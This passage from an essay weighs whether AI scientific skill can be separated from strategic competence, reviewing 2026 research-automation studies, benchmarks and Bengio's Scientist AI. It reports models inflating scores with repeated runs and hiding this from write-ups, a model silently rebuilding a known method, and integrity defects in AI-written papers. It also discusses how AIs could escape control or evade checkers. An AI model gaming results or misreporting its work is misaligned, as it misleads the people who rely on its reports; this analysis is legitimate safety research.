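| What does the system model? | Chemistry and code, plus whatever else GPT-4 learned from broad data | Biomedicine and other sciences, plus whatever else Gemini learned | Biology and data analysis, plus whatever else its two models learned |
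| Over which actions, and how far ahead, does it search? | Web searches, calculations and robot commands, up to one finished experiment | Hypotheses and plans for testing them, over about two days for the bacteria | Hypotheses, experiments and follow-up studies, over more than one round |
| What can it affect? | A liquid-handling robot and its plates | A ranked list of proposals | Proposals and analyses that people act on |
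| What did people supply? | The reactions, the ingredients and hands to move the plates | Goals, limits on the search, the choice of candidates and all the laboratory work | The disease, the laboratory work and checks on the analysis |

King's 0-to-5 scale of scientific autonomy helps to show when broad competence is needed. At level 3, people set the question and list the possible actions, and the system chooses and runs the experiments. Adam shows that a fixed procedure can do this in a narrow field. A system doesn't need a general-purpose model to choose between listed tests, adjust a recipe or operate a robot, although such a model makes it much easier to set up the equipment for a new task.

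At level 4, a system forms its own smaller questions and hypotheses within a field. Co-Scientist and Robin do part of this, and broad knowledge clearly helped. One of Co-Scientist's successful drugs for liver fibrosis, vorinostat, was already an approved cancer treatment, so proposing it meant connecting two diseases. But that knowledge was all within biomedicine, so a model trained only on scientific papers and manuals might have made the same connection, just as a prover trained only on mathematics might find links between distant areas of mathematics.

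*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) suggests that success by such agents would show that scientific reasoning can come from language, without an explicit world model. That may be true, but a language model may still have an implicit one, and the theorem by Richens and colleagues also covers implicit models.

Level 5 requires a system to decide which problems are important, invent new methods and carry out long programmes without direction. King thinks no existing system matches a first-rate human scientist at this. In all of these cases, people chose the disease or the reaction, decided what would count as success, and obtained the money and the laboratory. No agent had to deal with a rival. These tasks are the parts of science most likely to need general strategic competence, and the laboratory work so far hasn't tested whether an AI could do them.

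## How the same models perform on open-ended research and strategy

GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The research group Epoch AI had the same model run a small experiment on other AI models. Astra allowed those models so few tokens that 22% of the runs couldn't produce an answer, then treated the failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A single model did both jobs, which avoids the differences in design, data and size that make AlphaFold hard to compare with a chatbot.

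Machine-learning research is a convenient place to look for such gaps because its experiments are computer programs. An agent can carry out a whole project without robots or living cells, and programming is one of the things these models do best.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a study from Epoch, tested whether an AI could match a recent human discovery. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

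The score is the share of SDPO's improvement that the agent's own method achieved:

(agent's result − baseline) / (SDPO's result − baseline).

The percentages here are the share of SDPO's improvement over the baseline that a model's method achieved. If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a method that reached 51.5 would get 15%. GPT-5.6 Sol got 35% on a generous assessment, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar training times, it got 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

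Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. If a useless method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The transcripts show that both models knew this would mislead. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up.

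Newer models did better, but they had probably read about SDPO in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several disappointing experiments. Even when Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the SDPO paper, it didn't match the original result, so having the right idea was only part of the difficulty.

The task had a numerical target, so the failure can't be due to a vague goal. Other systems have found better training methods when they had a number to improve. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a program tested many of a model's ideas in parallel and used the results to guide further search. It found a method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for a standard one. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable introduced new ideas for training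 an image classifier quickly, while two earlier models mostly shortened the training schedule. One likely difference is how much computing a mistake wastes. An agent with 3,000 hours of computing must decide which ideas deserve a full test and which results to believe. A program needs much less judgement if it can test every idea with little computing.

People can supply some of that judgement. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Participants had eight hours to speed up a training script with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

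### Two rejected papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents research questions that, unlike Epoch's test, had no number to raise. The questions were the central ones from two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers graded the agents' answers as if reviewing for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is given data that differ from the data it is suited to.

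Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra money for experiments and full web access. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first ideas were good, and both authors said they resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. The personas agent planned to explore for 42 hours and compare three methods, but settled on the first method after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and spent the rest of the project arguing that no good detector was possible, a claim its evidence didn't support.

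Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents recognised many of these faults but didn't act on them. Each agent could have a copy of the model review its draft, and this reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. When an outside AI reviewer was more generous, they gave its opinion too much weight.

They also managed their resources badly. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared itself done seven hours before the deadline, just after another rejection. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, that agent made the opposite mistake and used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Deciding how to spend a limited budget over a week is a basic part of general strategic competence.

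The agents' engineering was much better. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the study, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They couldn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The same limit may have lowered Fable 5's score in Epoch's test.

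The evidence on honesty is mixed. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents faked or hid results to make a stronger case, while Owen and Bye found both of their models inflating scores. A larger study of 135 AI-written papers, reported in EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*, found integrity defects in 114 of them, and none of the 135 met all of the scientists' criteria.

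### Everyday research work

Most people couldn't invent a method worthy of a top conference, so Epoch also tested models on its staff's regular work, which includes planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) listed what a manager would require of each piece of work and measured the share of those requirements that each model met. The best two models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

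Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work the models produced, and the requirements they met may have been the easier ones, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that the models can do 65% of the job. The models were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a chart with too much information.

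In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, and again none met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, and a model that can't tell which work is better will have trouble improving its own.

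### Training scientific conduct

These weaknesses might persist because developers train models mostly on tasks with clear answers. Falck, Sabri and colleagues tried training a model on messier research in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026). They took 100 papers on machine learning and its scientific uses, removed one results figure at a time and asked an agent to reproduce it. The agent had an hour and a seventh of a chip, which was often too little to repeat the full experiment, so it often had to design a smaller one that still tested the paper's claim.

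No simple check can grade this work, because a copied or invented figure might look perfect. Another AI model wrote a list of criteria for each task, and a third acted as the judge. The judge examined the agent's code and gave a score between 0 and 1 on five points:

- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well it supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
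- how well the agent used its computing time
- whether the agent followed its instructions and avoided cheating.

Training reinforced the behaviour that earned high scores on 242 of these tasks. The resulting agent, Faraday, has 27 billion parameters and instructs a coding agent that runs on the much larger GPT-5.5. Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 73% of machine-learning tasks. On tasks from papers about AI for science, a field excluded from its training, it beat them on 60%. Its average lead there was 6% over Claude and 8% over GPT-5.5. Human experts also preferred Faraday's work in cases where the judge had rated it higher.

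Faraday was more likely to build the mechanism that a paper described, and less likely to write the expected answer into its code. This suggests that developers can train good scientific conduct to some extent, even in a fairly small model. But every task came with a published claim and a description of the method, so Faraday never had to decide which question to ask or when to abandon one.

Falck and colleagues improved Faraday's scientific judgement with practice on research alone, without teaching it anything about business or politics, which is some evidence for separation. But that practice included dividing up work, directing another agent and using a limited budget well, which managers also do. Falck and colleagues measured only replication, so we can't tell from their results whether the practice also made Faraday a better manager.

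| Question | Epoch's training-method test | The rejected papers | Faraday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem? | Epoch's researchers | The authors of two unpublished papers | Its developers, from published papers |
| How is success checked? | By comparison with SDPO's results | By the authors, acting as reviewers | By an AI judge with a list of criteria |
| What does the system model? | Machine learning and code, plus whatever else it learned from broad data | The same | The same, plus what it learned about replication |
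| Over which actions, and how far ahead, does it search? | Ideas and training runs, within 3,000 hours of computing | Hypotheses, experiments and drafts, over six days | Small experiments and instructions to a coding agent, for an hour |
| What can it affect? | Files and training runs, with no internet access | A virtual machine, rented chips and the open web | Files and a coding agent, with internet access |
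| What did people supply? | Starting code and a strong baseline | The question, the budgets, AI review tools and an extra day | The paper, except for one figure |

### Measures of strategy

Strategy games test planning over many steps. In *Slay the Spire*, a player builds a deck and fights a series of enemies, so a card chosen early can decide a fight much later. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty.

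ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. MindStudio points out that GPT-6 Astra had an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while older models in OpenAI's comparison did not. The organisation behind the test cautions that a near-perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence. Still, a system that quickly learns what its actions do in a new environment has an important part of general strategic competence.

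These games lack rivals who study a player's habits and change their plans. Simulated businesses, negotiations and games with several players come closer to testing general strategic competence, but their scores are harder to interpret because they depend on the other participants. If four copies of one model play a four-player game with a single winner, each wins 25% of the time on average, however good the model is. In a negotiation, suppose a seller would accept $60 and a buyer would pay up to $100. If they agree on $75, the seller gains $15 of the $40 available, which might reflect a weak seller or a very strong buyer. A simulated company's profit depends on how cleverly its simulated competitors behave.

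The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models also succeed in hard simulated network intrusions, although the networks had no active defenders.

METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete by how long those tasks take people. A model that can usually finish tasks that take a person eight hours has a *time horizon* of eight hours, even if it needs only 20 minutes. METR updated its measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week. The length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which would increase it about tenfold in a year.

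METR found that models performed much worse on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model may therefore have a time horizon of a week in programming but fail at a much shorter task in another field.

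Time horizons also seem to be much shorter in ordinary work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measurements with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based time horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. Part of this difference may not reflect ability, because staff at these companies may give AI a different mix of tasks from METR's.

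### A common factor in test scores

Most of these findings concern the weaknesses of particular models, but when many models are compared, those that do well on one test usually do well on the others. Someone might conclude that there is a single general ability, and that a model can't be excellent at science without also becoming good at strategy.

Invented scores for four models show how the statistics work:

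| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Running a business | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46 | 32 | 27 | 35 |
| B | 53 | 48 | 34 | 45 |
| C | 62 | 55 | 48 | 55 |
| D | 79 | 65 | 51 | 65 |

The three tests have averages of 60, 50 and 40, so the business test is the hardest. One simple estimate of the common factor is how far each model's average lies from the overall average of 50. Model D's average is 15 points above it. If only the common factor affected D's scores, we would expect 75, 65 and 55. Its actual scores differ from these by +4, 0 and −4.

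Statisticians square such differences so that positive and negative ones don't cancel out. Across all 12 scores, the squared differences between models' averages add up to 1,500, and the squared remainders add up to 78. The common factor therefore accounts for

1,500 / (1,500 + 78) ≈ 95%

of the variation, after allowing for how hard each test is. Real analyses usually let the factor affect some tests more than others, but the principle is the same.

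Even when the common factor's share is as high as 95%, one model's lead over another can vary widely by skill. D beats C by 17 points in mathematics but only 3 in business. The share also depends on which models are in the table, and it falls to about 75% with only C and D. Including old, weak models makes the common factor look stronger, because large differences in overall quality hide the smaller differences between skills.

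The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and Epoch also publishes versions for separate fields. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found a similar pattern on their own benchmark, which covers 11 fields from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was weak at software engineering.

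The part of performance that Epoch's index doesn't capture may be larger for open-ended work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the index, but they were 17 points apart on the tasks from Epoch's staff. The index evidently doesn't capture something that matters a great deal when a person has to use the result.

Even a very strong common factor couldn't show that separation is impossible, because companies train their models in similar ways. When a company has more money, it usually builds a larger model, gives it more text of every kind and adds practice in many fields. Mathematics and strategy can then improve together without either causing the other. In a simple model of this,

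mathematics = C + e₁ and strategy = C + e₂,

where C is the total investment in a model and e₁ and e₂ are unrelated differences between models. If C has a variance of 9 and the other two have variances of 1, the correlation between mathematics and strategy is 9/10. But extra practice in mathematics alone would raise only e₁ and leave strategy where it was.

The sample also leaves out the systems that matter most for this question, such as AlphaFold, which would score zero on nearly every test in Epoch's index. Adding many such systems would weaken the correlation without changing any general-purpose model. Testing whether training can separate scientific capability from strategic competence requires a controlled experiment, such as comparing a broad model with one trained only on mathematics. The common factor is better evidence about what companies will probably build, since their current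 methods tend to improve all capabilities at once.

### A lasting gap or a short delay

In their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. They accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. All three worked on the study of the two rejected papers, so the essay and that study aren't independent.

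The usual explanation for the gap is that reinforcement learning needs results that developers can check quickly, but a research direction may take years to prove worthwhile. If developers keep relying on automatic checks, checkable skills should keep improving faster. Naam's comparison gives some support to the claim that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal time horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than forecast.

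Others expect a short delay. Hong and colleagues think AI will reach the required standard on more and more tasks. Epoch has already dropped one task from its test, a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one attempt. The best average on Epoch's staff tasks rose from 65% in October to 82% in November. The two rounds may not be perfectly comparable, but a rise this large doesn't suggest a fixed limit. Owen and Bye similarly say that recent models do far better on their test than models from a year ago would have. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and says its remaining gaps are no longer simple errors.

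Both sides can be right about the present. If AI scores 95% on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones, and a year later scores 99% and 80%, the gap has narrowed from 35 points to 19, but an employer who needs 90% still can't delegate the open-ended work. People who track scores will see rapid progress even though the range of jobs that can be delegated barely changes until the score passes the threshold.

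It matters a lot whether AI can judge open-ended work well enough for models to be trained on its judgements. Faraday suggests that it can when the judge has the original figure to compare with. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents reviewing their own drafts never recommended acceptance. This is weaker evidence, because both papers were poor and the same reviewer might reject everything. Epoch found that models prefer their own output to better human work, which is more worrying because a model trained on such judgements would learn to repeat its mistakes.

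Reliable AI judges of research would let developers train models to choose good questions and abandon bad ones without waiting years for results. A reliable judge of business plans would be harder to build, because a plan that looks excellent may fail when a competitor cuts its prices. Models could therefore become as good at open-ended research as at checkable tasks well before they become as good at strategy.

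## Scientist AI and other designs that leave out agency

AlphaFold can't pursue goals in the wider world partly because it has no information about that world. General-purpose models have this information, and companies keep training them to act on it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, proposes *Scientist AI*, a system with broad knowledge and no goals. It would do science without agency, but it would still know about people, money and power.

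### Knowledge without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 paper that set out the idea, divides agency into three parts. *Intelligence* is the ability to gain knowledge and reason with it. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is almost completely paralysed, may be very intelligent but has practically no affordances. *Goal-directedness* means preferring one outcome to another.

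A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that labels photographs as cats or dogs is not goal-directed if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, but its developers give it a slight preference if they count mistakes about cats double. By this standard, a language model trained only to predict text has no goals of its own, although companies usually then train it to satisfy users.

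| | Intelligence | Affordances | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Narrow | Output of coordinates | None |
| Chess engine | Narrow | Legal moves | Prefers winning |
| General-purpose model in a scaffold | Broad | Files, websites, sometimes instruments | Comes from its training and its instructions |
| Scientist AI, as planned | Broad | Output of probabilities | None |

The 2025 paper argues that an AI needs all three parts to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger. Scientist AI would have no goals and very few affordances.

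The system would give more weight to theories that fit the data and are simple. Each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its starting weight, so a theory 10 bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The system would then average the predictions of all theories that remain plausible. Suppose two equally plausible theories disagree about a new drug, one giving a 40% chance of liver damage and the other 0%. Scientist AI would report 20%, while an ordinary network might settle on the second theory and report no risk.

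The 2025 paper also claims that such a system could propose hypotheses and design experiments without being an agent. Scientist AI would give scientists the probabilities they need to compare experiments by expected information gain, which are the current probability of each hypothesis and the probability of each result if that hypothesis is true. This calculation considers only the hypotheses on the list, a weakness that Scientist AI's broad knowledge would help with. People would still decide what an answer is worth and do the experiment.

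### The Predictor and the Explainer

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the design more exactly. Its core is the *Predictor*, a neural network that receives a context x and a statement y and returns

Q(y | x),

its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. The correct answer, for training purposes, is the probability that follows from a fixed dataset and some neutral starting assumptions.

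Most text records what somebody said, which may not be true. Developers would therefore sort the data into two forms before training. A *factual statement* records a measurement, the output of a computation or a proven result. A *communication act* records that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims on its website that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The dataset would record as true only that the society made this claim, and the Predictor would have to work out whether it is true.

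An ordinary language model learns to continue the website's text as its writers would. The Predictor could instead assign a high probability to the society making the claim and a very low one to the claim being true. Bengio and colleagues hope this will also stop the Predictor from picking up human goals. If a character in a story begs not to be switched off, the Predictor would treat the plea as evidence about the character or the author, not as an example to imitate.

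Outside mathematics and measurement, few records are factual statements, so the Predictor might get little training in estimating what is true. A second component, the *Explainer*, is meant to address this by generating unobserved facts that could account for the records. When a company says its compound lowers blood pressure, the Explainer must include "the compound lowers blood pressure" among the possible explanations, and the Predictor then estimates how likely that statement is to be true.

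The Explainer also helps to answer questions. Suppose a doctor asks whether a compound will help patients, and the Explainer suggests that it might block a certain enzyme. If the Predictor gives that a 70% chance, and gives the compound a 50% chance of helping if it blocks the enzyme and 10% if it doesn't, the answer is

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 38%.

The doctor can inspect and dispute the intermediate step. However, the network might contain information that never appears in such statements, and Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved this problem.

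### Training that ignores consequences

A forecaster who is paid for accuracy can profit by making the world easier to predict. If a trusted forecaster announces that a bank will fail, frightened customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. To remove this incentive, Bengio and colleagues require *consequence-invariant* training. Developers may correct the Predictor for giving the wrong probability of a future event, but they may not reward it for causing the event. They also may not choose between two versions by seeing which has better effects after release. They may use what they learn after release only as data for a later training run.

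In one of their examples, a marker moves left or right along a line, one step at a time, and the Predictor's forecast affects the movement. If the Predictor gives a 70% chance of a step to the right, the chance becomes 70%, and the same holds for any forecast between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in this range is accurate, so requiring accuracy would not stop the Predictor from steering the marker.

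Let b(z) be the forecast chance of a step to the right from position z, minus one half. For a consequence-invariant Predictor,

b(−z) = −b(z).

A push to the right at −3 must therefore come with an equal push to the left at +3. To steer the marker to +5 from any position, the Predictor would have to push right at both −3 and +3, which the rule forbids. But the rule allows steering it to 0, because that takes equal and opposite pushes on the two sides. The protection depends on symmetries like this one, and Bengio and colleagues have not worked out how many useful symmetries the real world has.

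Sometimes several different forecasts would each be accurate if released. Forecasting a 5% chance that a bank will fail might reassure its customers enough to keep the risk that low, while forecasting a 90% chance might alarm them enough to make failure that likely. Choosing which forecast to release therefore affects what happens to the bank. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the scaffold, which must follow written rules that people can inspect.

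### When to withhold an answer

The scaffold also checks whether an answer is too dangerous to release. People first specify a harmful event. The Predictor then estimates its probability if the scaffold releases the answer and if it doesn't, and the scaffold compares the two using *log-odds*:

log-odds of p = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 0.5% to 2%. The log-odds would rise from −5.29 to −3.89, an increase of about 1.4. This exceeds a threshold of 1, so the scaffold would withhold the answer. If the probability rose only to 1%, the increase would be about 0.7 and the scaffold would release the answer.

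A threshold of 1 lets an answer multiply the odds of harm by up to about 2.7. This is strict for rare harms and lenient for likely ones. The scaffold would withhold an answer that raised a risk from 1 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000, but release one that raised a risk from 50% to 70%. A designer could fix this by also limiting how much the probability itself can rise.

Small increases can also add up. Ten answers that each add 0.5 to the log-odds would all pass the check, but together they would raise the probability of harm from 0.5% to about 43%. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume, without proof, a separate condition on the total risk from everything the system releases. They also assume that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which may be false when a doctor urgently needs a warning.

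The same check could apply to actions that another AI proposes. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor would estimate the chances that the patch fixes the flaw, interrupts an essential service or creates a new weakness, and the scaffold would compare these estimates with limits set in advance.

### The safety bound

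These checks fail if the Predictor itself is wrong in a dangerous way, for instance if it rates a long series of harmful answers as safe. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces such a Predictor:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

Among untrained networks with about the same overall error, some share would be dangerous. R is the largest such share at any level of error, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

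To show why R might be tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might take 100 bad replies to each, so the Predictor would have to pass 10,000 replies that it should have stopped. If each mistake had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability would be

0.01¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues stress that the figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The caution is necessary because a network's mistakes often share a cause. If 1% of networks treated flattery as harmless, and that alone led them to pass all 10,000 replies, R would be about 1%. Bengio and colleagues accept that a systematic mistake like this would be dangerous but expect it to be rare.

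They expect C to be small because training never rewards harm and so doesn't directly favour dangerous networks. Training could still favour them by accident if some feature that reduces error also makes a network dangerous. Nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Testers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous networks with similar error, but failing to find them wouldn't prove that R is small. The theorem follows from an assumed limit on C in a few lines of algebra, so whether it offers much reassurance depends almost entirely on these two unknown numbers.

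Even a perfect Predictor would be honest only about what the data support. It could approve a toxic chemical if the data contained no sign of toxicity. The bound doesn't cover such mistakes, misuse by people, or several Predictors working together. Bengio and colleagues have no finished method for sorting raw text into factual statements and communication acts. Their results also don't prevent anyone from using the Predictor inside an agent.

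Their paper is theoretical and includes no experiments. According to the 2025 paper, researchers had tried the relevant methods only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than the leading models. LawZero (2026), the research organisation Bengio founded, announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing power to help train and test core components of Scientist AI at scale.

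The full plan would be expensive because it requires training a new model from scratch, to avoid the human drives that an existing language model might have absorbed. Bengio and colleagues suggest a cheaper test. Developers could train an existing model further on data sorted into facts and claims, and see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately. This would show whether the sorting works in practice, but it wouldn't confirm the safety bound.

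### Tool AI and AI services

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a simpler proposal in 2011 and developed it in a later essay. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes his comparison of two programs. Both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then carries out the action, while a *tool AI* shows the user its calculation and the alternatives. Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps, which has no reason to trick a driver into taking a particular route. He thought that programmers could nearly always choose what a program does after the calculation, and that a very capable tool would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

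This works only if the program doesn't choose its words for their effect. *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* gives the example of a medical program that picks whichever report would get rid of a disease. It might pick one so frightening that the patient dies, because the disease would then be gone too. A true tool would work out the answer first and decide separately how to present it.

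An honest tool might still recommend handing over control. *Tools want to become agents* points out that someone who asks for the best plan wants it to make good use of their resources, which include the AI, so the best plan may be to let the AI run the project. Scientist AI is somewhat more restricted than Karnofsky's tool, because the Predictor rates statements and doesn't search for the best action.

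Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, would instead divide research and development among many bounded systems, an approach he calls *comprehensive AI services*. In a drug project, one service might propose molecules, another predict their side effects and a third plan the tests. Each would finish its task and stop. Services would also build new services, so AI could speed up AI research without any single system in charge of it. According to *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, Drexler takes it as given that the dangers of agents are important.

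The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that special-purpose software could cover a whole economy, because there are too many tasks and they change before anyone can write a program for each. Services that build other services are a reasonable answer, but someone still has to choose the services and combine their results, just as someone has to fit together the parts of a cancer project. An AI that did this coordinating, as Claude did when it designed proteins, would need much of the broad competence that the design was meant to avoid.

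### Why tools might lose to agents

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that designs without agency will lose to agents in two ways. The first is economic, since people want results more than advice. A driver who asks for directions, for example, would rather be taken to the destination. People who check an AI's work also slow it down, and as they rely on it they lose the skill to catch its mistakes.

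In one of Branwen's examples, YouTube had a recommendation system that predicted the next video a user would watch. The company replaced it with one trained by reinforcement learning, which also accounted for the later effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher called the new system YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, and said it could lead users "toward a different state". The example supports Branwen's economic point and shows why Bengio wants to keep such effects out of training.

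The second argument is that agents will be more intelligent. A system learns faster if it can choose, and Branwen finds useful choices at every level:

- which parts of a question to examine, and for how long
- which examples to train on
- which new data to request
- how to design the network itself
- which experiments to run in the outside world.

The gains can be very large. Suppose a catalyst stops working at some temperature between 0 and 1,024 °C, and a chemist wants to find it to within one degree. Testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time takes 10 tests. Testing at random temperatures would take about 2,000 to reach the same precision on average.

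Data from human experts also have gaps, because experts avoid obvious mistakes. A Go program trained only on human games can make serious mistakes in positions no sensible player would reach. AlphaGo reached professional level by copying people, but it needed games against itself to surpass them. Branwen adds that an agent can do anything a tool can, because it can choose not to act when acting wouldn't help. The best agent should therefore be at least as good as the best tool.

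### How well the objection holds

That last point is correct about the best possible agent, but it doesn't show that developers could train such an agent or trust it. Branwen acknowledges that the agent would need enough data to learn when not to act. The point also doesn't establish how large the agent's advantage would be.

Most of the choices on Branwen's list don't require goals in the outside world. Language models already choose which parts of their input to examine, and a few lines of code can find the midpoint of a temperature range. Bengio and colleagues would allow Scientist AI to search databases and run simulations if this makes its current answer more accurate. If a component learns to choose these searches, its training should reward better predictions rather than effects on the world.

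AlphaGo's success also gives Bengio's approach some support. The 2025 paper says that the rules of Go fit on about a page, and that a program can use them to generate unlimited practice games. A good theory of chemistry might similarly generate practice questions for the Predictor, with no need to act in the real world. But the rules of Go are exact and known in advance. The paper says this method has worked less well when a system must first learn the rules, as it must in most of science.

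Branwen's argument is most convincing about research judgement. Today's agents often choose poor experiments and give up on good ideas too soon. The obvious remedy is letting them run many projects and rewarding the ones that turn out well. Bengio and colleagues rule this out for the Predictor because it would be rewarded for the effects of its own actions. If research judgement comes mainly from practice, Scientist AI would be weakest at the skill that current AI most needs to improve.

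Events since Branwen wrote the essay have mostly supported its economic forecast. The best AI systems of 2026 are general-purpose models that companies train with reinforcement learning and sell as agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that companies do this because users want it, and that training for effectiveness tends to make models more driven. This is good evidence about what the market rewards, but much weaker evidence about how good a Predictor would be with the same investment.

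A Predictor could also be valuable without replacing agents, because companies could use it to check what their agents propose. But the 2025 paper says the checking system must be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent might find a way around it. So the Predictor would have to keep up with agents even if it never competed with them for customers.

### A predictor in a loop

A good enough Predictor might need only a short program to become an agent:

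1. The program lists some possible actions.
2. For each action, it asks the Predictor how likely the action is to achieve a goal that the user has written.
3. It carries out the most promising action.
4. It adds the result to the context and starts again.

This program chooses actions for their expected outcomes, so it is an agent even though the Predictor inside it is not. The mathematical results on world models also support this view, since a planner can use an accurate model to pursue any clearly defined goal. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly describes today's language-model agents as text predictors joined to scaffolds.

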